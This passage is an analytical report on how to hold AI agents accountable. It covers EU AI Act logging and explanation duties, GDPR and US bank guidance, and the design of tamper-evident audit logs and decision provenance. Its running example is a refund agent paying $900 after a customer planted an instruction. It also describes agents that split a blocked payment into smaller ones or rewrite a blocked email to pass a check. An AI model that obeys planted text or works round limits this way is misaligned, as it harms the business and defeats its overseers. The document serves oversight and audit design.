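Companies were supposed to get the practical detail from technical standards. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to a European standard, a provider that follows that standard is legally presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirements. Mahale searched for such a reference in 2026 and found none.

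Two draft standards concern logging. The European one, prEN 18229-1, comes from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, and was open for public enquiry until 20 August 2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final-draft stage by June, according to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*. Smith explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft and says it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events.

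Mahale criticises the Commission's request for the European standard because the request specifies no log content of its own. Its 32 words on record-keeping amount to an instruction to cover everything in Article 12. Mahale calls this circular, because Article 12 itself leaves the detail open. Mahale had not read the draft standard and allows that it may be more specific.

The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), looks more substantial than the request. Its table of contents lists clauses on storage, retention, privacy and protecting logs, and on events for each of Article 12's purposes, with a separate clause for remote biometric identification. According to the introduction, the draft includes requirements for "how to determine exactly which events are logged", and another clause covers continually reassessing that choice. The standard therefore seems to provide a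 method for choosing events more than a fixed list. If so, two banks could follow it correctly and have different logs for similar credit agents. That may be sensible for a standard that covers every sector, but it would make the logs harder for an outsider to compare.

### Is the right to an explanation ahead of the logs?

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and must have legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

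Mahale argues that this right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but that companies will not have to keep the matching logs until 2 December 2027. For about sixteen months, the Act would not require anyone to keep the records that could support an explanation.

The Official Journal confirms that Article 86 of the Act applies from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 19 and 26, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX and keeps the Act's general starting date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says instead that the practical reach of Article 86 follows the postponed timetable for high-risk systems.

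The two views are compatible if the right is formally in force but applies to almost nothing. The amended Article 111(2) supports that reading. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards. "Operators" includes deployers, who owe the explanation. Every Annex III system in use today entered service before 2 December 2027, so on a literal reading a bank could refuse an Article 86 request about any of them. Article 111(2) makes an exception to this limit for the Act's list of prohibited practices, but not for Article 86. The rule that classifies an Annex III use as high-risk is also in a postponed section.

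A court might still decide otherwise. The Omnibus's recital on this exemption discusses providers, certification and the sale of further units, not the rights of people affected by a decision. A judge could conclude that lawmakers meant to spare manufacturers some paperwork and did not intend to make a right they had left in force ineffective. But the literal reading is strong enough that Mahale's gap looks smaller in practice than the dates suggest.

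On that reading, an older system whose design never changes significantly could stay outside both the logging duties and Article 86 indefinitely, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030. Much then depends on what counts as a significant change. Companies regularly replace the language model under an agent or rewrite its instructions. If a new model counts, few agents will keep the exemption for long.

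It is also unclear how much of a record an Article 86 explanation would need. Mahale reads the article narrowly, as covering the system's role and the substance of the decision but not how the system produced its output. On that reading, a bank could say that its agent recommended refusal, that a loan officer agreed, and that the applicant's income was the main reason. It could say this without the agent's full trajectory, but then nobody could check whether income really was the reason. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues for a much fuller explanation in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says the explanation should cover the specific data used and how it led to the outcome, so that people can recognise a violation of their rights and complain about it. A company could hardly provide that without good logs.

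### The GDPR's burden of proof

Data protection law already fills part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, applies to personal data whether or not a system is high-risk. Article 5(1) lists principles such as fairness, accuracy and collecting no more data than necessary. Article 5(2), headed "accountability", requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to comply with those principles and "be able to demonstrate" that it does.

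This puts the burden of producing evidence on the company. A controller that cannot show how it complied may be in breach for that reason alone. But the article places the duty on the organisation and does not require it to appoint someone who is personally accountable, as a British senior manager is. It also doesn't require a log, and other principles in the same article limit how much personal data a company may record and how long it may keep that data.

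The GDPR contains its own right to an explanation, which applies to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. BEUC describes the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which an algorithm rated a woman as too financially unreliable for a phone contract and the company refused to explain why, partly to protect its trade secrets. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind her actual result. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so BEUC concludes that the GDPR takes precedence where both could apply. Article 86 mainly extends the right to decisions in which a person takes part. Customers of a fully automated lender therefore did not have to wait until August 2026 for a right to an explanation, and the postponement of the AI Act's logging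 requirements does not excuse that lender from explaining its decisions.

### American banks and the missing guidance on agents

Since 2011, American bank regulators had published guidance on "model risk", the risk that a bank loses money or breaks the law because it relied on a faulty model or misused a sound one. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued the same guidance.

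According to the law firm memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2026), the 2011 version directed a bank's board or its delegates to approve the bank's model policies and review them every year. It also called for internal auditors to report their findings on models to the board. The new version replaces those instructions with a general remark about clear roles and "well-defined accountability", and it no longer sets a timetable for validating models. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the new version.

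The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to the OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. This is an odd result, since the guidance covers the statistical models that banks have used for decades but not the systems they understand least.

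Sullivan & Cromwell reply that agents are not exempt from supervision. The revised guidance recommends that banks use their broader risk-management and governance practices to decide what controls such systems need, and regulators can still act against unsafe or unsound practices. This is legally correct. A bank whose agent paid out customers' money without authority could not defend itself by pointing to the exclusion. But general duties do not specify how a bank should test an agent, what it should log or which officer should approve the launch, and examiners have no agreed standard for judging the bank's choices.

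The OCC promised in its bulletin that the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents, "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises companies to assess and limit an agent's risks before launch, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help end users act responsibly.

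Much of the framework's advice concerns the points where the refund case went wrong. A company should limit an agent to the tools and data its task needs, and require human approval at defined checkpoints, particularly before actions that are hard to reverse. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. This would help when several agents share an account and the log cannot show which of them made a payment. Companies should also divide responsibilities clearly among their own teams and their outside suppliers.

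Mahale found that the words "agent" and "agentic" do not appear in the AI Act's provisions on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems. The Act treats a chain of models and tools as a single AI system. Singapore's framework describes agents much better, but it is voluntary, so a company faces no penalty for ignoring it, though the company remains responsible under Singapore's ordinary law. The AI Act will eventually carry fines, but they will apply to a smaller set of systems, and the Act gives less guidance on what an agent's log should contain.

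### Which rules reach the refund agent?

Suppose the retailer is a Delaware company with shares listed in New York and also sells to customers in the EU. Most of the AI Act provisions discussed here probably do not apply to it. Handling refunds for shop purchases is not among the uses listed in Annex III. Annex III does include credit scoring, but it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, which probably covers the outside company's fraud score. Without a high-risk system, there is no duty to log under Article 12, no retention duty under Articles 19 and 26(6), and no right to an explanation under Article 86, now or in December 2027.

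The software company would still have one duty. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that since 2 August 2026 chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, whatever its risk class, unless this is obvious. The notice would tell the customer that an AI system was answering, but it would leave no record of why the system paid.

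The agent would probably be a high-risk system if the retailer let it decide which customers may pay in instalments and it assessed their creditworthiness to do so. The retailer might then have to keep logs for the agent's credit decisions but not for its refunds, even though the same model made both. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2027 as the deadline for the final ones.

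The GDPR does apply to EU customers, because their messages and order histories are personal data. The customer who received $900 is unlikely to complain, but one whose refund the agent refused might ask for an explanation. She would have to show that the refusal affected her significantly. It is uncertain whether a refused refund would qualify, although *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned only a phone contract. The retailer would be the controller, and the software company would normally be its processor, a firm that handles data on the controller's instructions. Under the GDPR, their contract must require the processor to allow audits and to give the retailer the information it needs to show that the processor is meeting its data protection duties. This makes it harder for the software company to treat the agent's log as a trade secret, though only where personal data is concerned.

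Sarbanes-Oxley is the most useful law here, although it isn't about AI. It applies to the refund no matter how low the AI Act rates the risk. The chief financial officer has to certify reports that depend on the company's controls, and the outside auditor may ask for evidence that refunds above $200 were approved. Neither has to wait for a customer to complain. An auditor who found the $900 payment would see at once that it lacked approval and could trace the fault to a payment tool with no limit.

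But the auditor could stop there, because financial reporting rules require evidence that the retailer authorised the payment and recorded it correctly. They do not require the retailer to keep the customer's message, the fraud score or the text the model was working from when it decided to pay. The retailer could meet its legal duties by fixing the limit and still have no record showing why the agent did not keep to it.

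## Audit logs: what they must record and how they are protected

An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that a company keeps so someone else can later check what happened. Most agents already leave logs, which engineers use to find bugs. But an auditor looking into the $900 refund would need a log that contains the facts the retailer's rules depend on, and good reason to believe that nobody had altered it.

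Nian and colleagues give the fullest account of what this requires. They treat accountability as the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the agent complied with policy and assign responsibility for any violation. They define auditability as having enough trustworthy evidence to do this, and auditing as the process of reconstructing what the agent did and reaching a verdict.

Their "accountability" is narrower than Bovens's because it ends with the auditor's verdict, leaving out the forum that questions the company and the consequences that may follow. Still, the distinction between auditability and auditing matters in practice. A company can commission an audit months after a bad refund, but it must make the agent auditable beforehand, because an auditor can't recover a detail that left no trace in any surviving record.

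### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict that an auditor should be able to give, which they write as:

*V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*)

Here *s* is the action being examined, *c* is the context in which the agent took it, and *ν* is the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy. *r* is the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* is the guarantee that protects the record. Each part of the verdict depends on a different condition.

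| Condition | The auditor's question | What the refund log would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The payment call, with its amount, order number and result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any refusals, retries, approvals and handoffs around the payment |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Every fact that the $200 rule depends on |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the payment tool back to whoever set the task in motion |
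| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

A log can list every action and still record too little to be useful. Suppose an agent made ten payments and the log lists all ten, but it records only the time and the tool's name, two of the four details needed to reconstruct each payment. Nian and colleagues would score the log's coverage at 1, because no action is missing, and its fidelity at 0.5, because half the details are missing.

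Lifecycle coverage matters because an action can look innocent out of context. In their example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites the email and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent wrote an acceptable email the first time or found a way around the check. Similarly, if the payment tool refused a $900 refund, the refund agent could pay five refunds of $180 instead.

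Logging software also tends to record the last step in the chain of responsibility better than the earlier ones. It can show that the refund agent called the payment tool, but it may not show which other agent or add-on asked for the refund. Evidence integrity supports the other four conditions, because even a detailed log is weak evidence if someone could have rewritten it.

By this definition, an agent is auditable if its log reaches a chosen threshold on each condition, for a chosen set of rules. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the thresholds, so a company's claim that its agent is "auditable" means little unless the company names the rules and thresholds it used. They also consider only rules that a program can check, such as the $200 limit. This excludes a rule against revealing anything that could identify a customer, because someone has to judge what would identify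 her.

### One missing field

Suppose the retailer's log of the refund looks like this:

| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:11 | Order lookup | Order 5817, $900 |
| 2 | 14:02:13 | Fraud score received | 12 out of 100 |
| 3 | 14:02:16 | Payment call | Order 5817, $900, accepted |
| 4 | 14:02:18 | Message sent | Refund confirmation |
| 5 | 14:02:19 | Session closed | Task complete |

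The auditor cannot use the log to decide whether the payment broke the retailer's rule, which requires a person to approve any refund above $200. Entry 3 gives the amount, but no entry has a field for approval. Perhaps nobody approved the payment, or perhaps a manager did and the software had nowhere to record it.

Nian and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. Let *F* be the set of fields needed to decide a rule *R*, and let *S* be the steps whose records could supply those fields. If any field in *F* appears in none of those records, then *R*(*L*) = ⊥, where *L* is the log and ⊥ means that the rule is undecidable. The proof is that deciding *R* requires every field in *F*, and only the records of *S* could supply them.

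They admit that this "is not a deep result", and it comes close to restating what it means for a field to be required. The result is useful because the fault lies in the log's design, so every entry shares it. If the retailer logged another million refunds in the same format, the auditor would be no better off. The log fails for exactly the refunds that the rule was meant to control. For a smaller refund, an amount of $150 is enough to show that the rule did not require approval.

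The retailer can fix this by adding an approval field, as long as the software fills it in every time. An entry of "approval: none" establishes a violation, but a blank is still ambiguous. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a sequel to the work of Nian and colleagues, adds that when the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the period in question. If the retailer's approval system lost an hour of data that afternoon, a missing approval doesn't show that none was given.

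Who fills in the field also matters. Zhao describes a hypothetical case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent emails a document to a journalist after someone clicks a confirmation in its chat window, and the agent's own log records the confirmation. But the firm's authorization server, the separate system that issues permissions, has no grant covering that email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false under the policy the auditor is applying, even if the person who clicked sincerely meant to approve the email.

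The refund agent shows why this strictness makes sense. The customer's planted text could have included the words "a manager has approved this", and the agent might have copied them into its log. An approval is much better evidence if it comes from a system the agent cannot write to. The approval should also name the order and the amount. Otherwise, a manager's approval of a $90 refund could be attached to a $900 one.

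### How a hash chain exposes a change

Once the log has the right fields, the auditor has to know that nobody has edited them. The usual way to check this is with a hash chain, which goes back at least to work by the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey in the 1990s. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length, and the same data always produces the same code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data that share a code.

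In a hash chain, the code for each entry depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, *H* is the hash function, *hᵢ* is the resulting hash, and *h₀* is a fixed starting value. The software stores each hash alongside its entry.

Suppose an employee changes the amount in entry 3 from $900 to $90. When the auditor recalculates the chain, the hashes for entries 1 and 2 match the stored ones, but the hash for entry 3 does not match the stored *h₃*. The employee could overwrite *h₃* as well, but the software calculated *h₄* from the old *h₃*, so entry 4 would then fail the check. Correcting *h₄* would make entry 5 fail. To hide the change, the employee has to replace every hash from entry 3 to the end of the log.

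That will stop someone who can edit only the occasional row, but not an operator who controls the whole log and can quickly recalculate the remaining hashes so that the new chain passes every check. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls, acknowledges that if a privileged user rewrites the system's entire log table, an auditor can detect it only by comparing the log with a copy of the hash held elsewhere.

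The remedy is to give the latest hash to an outsider. If the retailer had sent *h₅* to an independent timestamping service that evening, a rewritten chain would end in a different hash and the auditor would see the mismatch. The outsider does not have to see the refund, because nobody can work backwards from *h₅* to the entries. The retailer could also record the hash on a blockchain or in a transparency log, a public or shared register that only accepts additions. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log inside the operator's own organisation is not enough, because everyone else still has to trust the operator.

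Lodging a hash protects only what is already in the log. If an operator falsifies the refund at 14:03 and lodges the hash at 18:00, the hash will match the false log. Entries written after one hash is lodged can also be rewritten until the next one is, so lodging a hash every minute provides much better evidence than lodging one every month.

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels:

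- Level 0: there is no protection, and someone can change entries without leaving a trace.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: someone also signs the entries, singly or in batches, with a digital signature.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

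The scale does not specify who holds the signing key. At level 3, an outsider is supposed to be able to verify the log without relying on the original system, but a retailer that holds the key can rewrite the log and sign it again. Zhao's later work addresses this by calling for another party to hold both the keys and a checkpoint. Against this kind of tampering, a level 2 log whose hashes go to an outsider every minute may be better evidence than a level 3 log kept entirely within the company.

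A company also cannot make up for failing to protect a log by signing it later. If the retailer signs an unprotected log after the customer's trick is discovered, the signature shows that nobody has changed the log since then, but not whether anyone changed it in the weeks before.

### What a valid chain cannot prove

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, even if it is wrong. If the outside company sent a fraud score of 92 and the retailer's software recorded 12, the entry would still have a valid hash.

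A valid chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident logging system for agents, lists completeness as an explicit non-goal because its guarantees cover only events that reach the recorder. If the agent made a second payment through a tool that wasn't connected to the log, the payment would be missing, but every link in the chain would still be correct.

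Entries can also disappear from the end of the log. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, imagines an agent that gets permission to refund $450 and pays it just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. When the database restarts, the chain is shorter but intact. An auditor trying to find out who authorised the refund finds no record of the authorisation and no sign that an entry is missing.

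Shaw tested how often this happens in a real system that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. The system saves a record of each decision to disk before it tells the agent to go ahead, and if it cannot save the record, it gives no decision. Over 70 runs, Shaw made parts of the system crash, freeze, slow down or run out of storage in 13 different ways. Out of 155,946 requests, no decision reached the requesting software without a matching record.

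For comparison, Shaw switched the database to a faster setting that reports a record as saved before it is on disk. Over five runs, crashes destroyed the records of seven decisions that the requesting software had already received. All the chains still passed verification, which shows that replaying a hash chain cannot rule out truncation unless the auditor has something outside the log to compare it with. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* describes replay as a way to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated a log, but without such a comparison this is wrong about truncation.

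The cautious design had the opposite, milder fault. The system recorded 287 decisions that the requesting software never received, and another 4,548 that arrived after the software had stopped waiting. A log entry that records permission for a refund therefore does not prove that the agent paid it.

Accountants have long dealt with both problems by comparing two records that different people keep. Zhao applies the same idea to agents. The retailer's auditor could match the agent's log against the bank's list of payments. A payment with no entry in the log points to an omission, and an entry with no payment points to a failed or invented action. The comparison works well for refunds because the money has to pass through the bank, but less well for actions that leave no trace outside the agent's log, such as reading a customer's file and doing nothing with it.

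### Are better logs practical?

Nian and colleagues support their argument with measurements from three tools they helped develop. The first scans software for security flaws. Across six well-known open-source agent projects, it reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical. Almost two-thirds involved tools that accept whatever the language model sends them without checking it, as the retailer's payment tool did.

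These security findings measure auditability only indirectly. It is plausible that a project with unchecked tool inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records of what its tools did, but the number of findings deserves little weight. When the researchers scanned another open-source assistant, OpenClaw, with a later version of the scanner, an automated check classed 615 of the 680 raw findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. The scans also covered no commercial systems, which may have better logs that outsiders cannot see.

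The evidence that good logging is feasible is stronger. The second tool, Aegis, intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's rules, and writes a signed and hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was under about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so no customer would notice the delay. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers chose the attacks themselves, so Aegis may not block every attack from someone who has studied it.

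Shaw found a larger slowdown from making sure that a record survives a crash. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the system was lightly loaded. Each customer organisation has a single chain, and entries must join it one at a time, so one organisation could make only about 58 decisions a second before delays grew too long. Shaw ran the tests on one laptop, and a company's servers would probably do better. Even the laptop's rate is far more than most retailers need for refunds, though perhaps not enough for a bank that runs thousands of agents.

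A company also has to decide whether its agent stops when the log is unavailable or carries on and leaves a marker showing the gap. Stopping makes sense for refunds, because a customer can wait ten minutes for a $900 refund, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that shuts off a leaking gas valve. The product Shaw tested carries on by default, so a company that wants the stricter behaviour has to ask for it.

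The third tool is for cases where the logs are missing. It hides a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed between 82% and 87% of the text correctly. In a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, correct attribution of agents fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with at most 4% for rival methods. A retailer could not fairly blame a supplier on evidence that weak. The pattern also has to be set up before the text is written, and it can identify who wrote a text but cannot trace payments. It would not help with the $900 refund, where only one agent was involved and nobody doubts that it wrote the confirmation.

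Together, these results weaken the claim in premise 3 that agents' records are incomplete. Companies can record what an agent did and what it had permission to do at a modest cost. But no one has yet shown the whole process working. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not taken any deployed system through all five conditions to a defensible verdict.

### Who should write and keep the records?

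The proposals for agent logs differ mainly in whose actions they cover and who does the recording. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* concentrates on the people who build and launch a system. In its three-layer design, small programs capture events, a hash-chained store keeps them, and auditors use tools to search and check the store. The log includes technical events, such as training runs and prompt changes, and three kinds of human decision: approvals, waivers (which allow exceptions to normal controls) and attestations (signed-off statements, for instance that testing was complete). The record of each decision includes its owner, reasons and scope.

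In the refund case, such a log could show who approved the launch of an agent with an unlimited payment tool, and whether anyone had waived a requirement to test it. A company could also require an approval entry before any deployment entry. But Nian and colleagues object that the design tracks a model's lifecycle rather than an agent's run, so it has no events for tool calls, retries or handoffs. The retailer would therefore also need a log of what the agent did during each run.

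Two proposals for recording the agent's own actions are Internet-Drafts. These are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and they lapse after six months unless renewed or replaced. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a single record format for every agent. Each record must include the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, and the hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. When a session ends normally, the agent writes a closing record with one hash for the whole session, which the company should store in a separate system.

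A common format would make it easier for an auditor to compare agents from different suppliers. But in Sharif's format, the fields for a person's intervention and the name of the language model are both optional. The refund agent could therefore follow the format and still produce a log from which an auditor cannot tell whether the agent followed the $200 rule.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, begin from the assumption that nobody should have to trust the agent. An agent that records itself can produce useful data, they argue, but cannot by itself give a third party proof that the operator is unable to deny. They want each participant to record its own part, with shared identifiers linking the records, and an independent service to store them. Their four types of record would divide up the refund as follows:

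- An interaction record holds the customer's message and the agent's reply.
- An action record holds the $900 payment as the payment service received it, whatever the agent reported.
- A delegation record shows what authority the retailer gave the agent.
- An authorization transition record shows any change in that authority, such as a manager's approval of a larger refund.

With the last type, an auditor could reconstruct what the agent had permission to do at 14:02:16. If the records are complete and contain no approval between the customer's message and the payment, the agent broke the rule.

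This design deals with false or mistaken logs better than Sharif's, because the agent's operator would need the payment service's help to falsify the record. It is also much harder to build, because the retailer can adopt a log format by itself but cannot make the fraud-score company keep records or use the same identifiers, which are needed to link the two firms' records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz accept that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

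Whatever the format, the companies involved have to divide the work. The software company has to build in the logging, because it decides what the agent can record about its inputs, tool calls and results. The retailer has to choose what to keep, protect the log and set up alerts, because it knows its own rules and will receive the complaints. Where several agents work together, the firm running the software that coordinates them is best placed to keep their records consistent. In the refund case, the software company could supply an approval field and the retailer could leave it switched off, so their contract should specify who checks that it is on.

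Even the best of these logs would show only the order of events. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* acknowledges that a reliable sequence does not establish that one event caused another.

### Full logs and privacy

Customers who write to the refund agent mention illnesses, divorces and debts when they ask for their money back. A log that lets an auditor reconstruct every decision also stores these details. It may hold passwords and confidential business information too, which makes it worth stealing. Such a log is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's limits on storing personal data, and customers can sometimes demand that a company erase their data. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not work out how to resolve it.

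Sharif's solution is to keep personal data out of the log. The agent may log only hashes of the customer's message and the payment details. If the retailer keeps the originals in a separate, better-guarded system, an auditor with access can hash them and confirm that they match the log. Without the originals, though, the auditor of the $900 refund would see that the agent called the payment tool but not how much it paid. The amount is one of the fields needed to check the $200 rule, so by Nian and colleagues' proposition, the log alone could not show whether the agent broke the rule.

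Hashing does not fully hide the data. Someone who suspects that a hash stands for a refund amount can hash every amount from $1 to $10,000 and look for a match, unless the software mixed in a secret random value before hashing. Sharif accepts that even hashed records can contain personal data and may need erasing.

Erasure conflicts with the purpose of a hash chain, which is to reveal deletions. Under Sharif's format, the company replaces the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that records when and why the entry was deleted. The next entry's hash no longer matches, so the tombstone also stores the original hash, and the checking software accepts the break. A company could abuse this by replacing an embarrassing entry with a tombstone and citing a customer's request. An auditor would see the deletion but would have to ask for the request.

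*aiAuthZ* has a neater method, which is to encrypt the sensitive content and calculate the chain from a hash of that content together with the decision. When the retention period ends, the system deletes the encrypted content and adds an entry recording the deletion. The chain still passes every check, and an auditor can still see that the agent paid and whether the rules allowed it. *Agent Flight Recorder* also encrypts content by default and lets the operator reveal one event at a time, so the retailer could show a regulator the disputed refund without revealing anyone else's.

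Audit records can leak information even when their content is secret. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that depositing a hash with an outside party reveals that something happened at a certain time. The identifiers that link records across firms can also let those firms follow one customer's activity from service to service. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service when nobody needs to link the records, and encrypting the linking identifiers so that only a particular auditor can read them. Both measures give the auditor more work, because someone has to hold the keys and be available when a dispute arises.

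Logs record employees as well as customers. *Accountability Capture*, by Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems at work. The survey was not specifically about AI agents, and most respondents had no more than five years' experience. Sixteen said their organisation had to record information it would rather not, and 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered records in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. A hash chain with an outside deposit would expose these changes, but it would not stop people from entering false information. Only 18 respondents were concerned that someone might reuse the records for another purpose, such as monitoring staff.

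A retailer could reasonably keep the basic record of each refund for years, including the amount, the approval and the hashes, and delete the customer's words after a few months unless there is a complaint. That would satisfy most auditors and protect most customers. But if someone discovered the planted instruction only after the deletion, the auditor could still prove that the agent had paid $900 without approval but could not read the instruction that led to the payment.

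## Decision provenance: tracing a decision across systems and organisations

The log of the $900 refund shows the order of events, but it does not show whether the payment depended on the fraud score, how the score was produced, or what has since relied on the payment. Some of that information is in other companies' systems.

Scientists record the provenance of their data, meaning where it came from and what they did to it, so that others can reproduce their results. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) proposed doing the same for decisions, by recording the flow of data into a decision, the organisations and systems that handled the data, and the effects that followed. They compare this to the way manufacturers track parts through a supply chain.

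A decision's later effects can be as important as its inputs. Suppose the retailer sends its refund records to the fraud-score company every night. The $900 refund becomes part of the customer's history, and other shops receive scores that reflect it. If the retailer then discovers the planted instruction, a provenance record would show which companies have relied on the bad data.

Singh and colleagues wrote about connected devices and "smart cities" before companies had agents built on language models. The problem they describe also arises with these agents, because one firm's output still becomes another firm's input. In their view, the law usually requires knowing which organisations were involved and roughly what they did with the data, and the record doesn't have to expose anyone's code. Once the record points to a particular system, investigators can examine that system more closely.

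### The refund as a graph

The most widely used format for provenance comes from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of anything in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a message. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity or activity, and can be a person or company as well as software.

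In the refund case, the entities are the customer's message, the order record, the fraud score, the decision to refund and the payment record. The activities are scoring the customer, deciding on the refund and paying it. PROV connects them with a small set of relations:

| PROV relation | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity drew on an entity | Deciding used the message, the order record and the fraud score |
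| wasGeneratedBy | An activity produced an entity | Deciding produced the decision to refund $900 |
| wasInformedBy | One activity used something that another produced | Paying used the decision |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity influenced the making of another | The decision may derive from the message, the score or both |
| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | The refund agent did the deciding |
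| wasAttributedTo | An entity came from an agent | The message came from the customer |
| actedOnBehalfOf | One agent worked for another | The refund agent worked for the retailer |

An auditor can start at the payment and work backwards to the decision and its three inputs. The auditor can trace the message to the customer, the order record to the retailer's own database, and the fraud score to the company that supplied it, but can't trace the score any further. The retailer knows the score was 12 out of 100, but not what data went into it, which version of the scoring model produced it, or whether the company confused this customer with someone else.

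Singh and colleagues observe that visibility is usually lost when data crosses a boundary like this one. Failures are also likely there, as *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* notes that they emerge "at the seams between organizations and subsystems". According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), there is still little empirical documentation of which firms in AI supply chains depend on which others.

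A shared format would make it easier to join the two companies' records. PROV provides a common data model into which different systems can translate their own records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a medical project, AIPassport, that already uses PROV. Its records let auditors look up where a dataset came from, how it was anonymised and who approved a model.

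Even a complete graph can mislead if the software has an odd rule about which records concern the same thing. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows that a system can apply such a rule consistently, with every record correct, although no document states the rule. Suppose the retailer's policy treats an edited refund request as the same request, but its software assigns a new request number after every edit. The agent could then pay $180 five times for one complaint, and the graph would show five separate requests, each correctly recorded and below the $200 limit.

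### Adding prompts and responses

PROV is older than today's agents and has no specific terms for what happens inside one. The graph of the refund has a single activity, "deciding", but an auditor would want to see the text the model received and what it wrote back. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to include AI agents, tool calls and model invocations (single requests to a language model). It links each invocation to its prompt, its response and the details of the model, including the provider and settings. These records are part of the same graph as the ordinary data and software around the agent.

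Souza and colleagues applied the model to a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. As the printer builds an object layer by layer, sensors collect data, a physics model predicts the results of different settings, and a scoring routine rates them. An agent built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then chooses a setting for the next layer. Each choice feeds into later ones, so one mistake can spread through the whole object. If a researcher notices a strange choice at layer 2, they can use the graph to find the prompt and response behind it, the sensor readings it started from and the later choices that relied on it.

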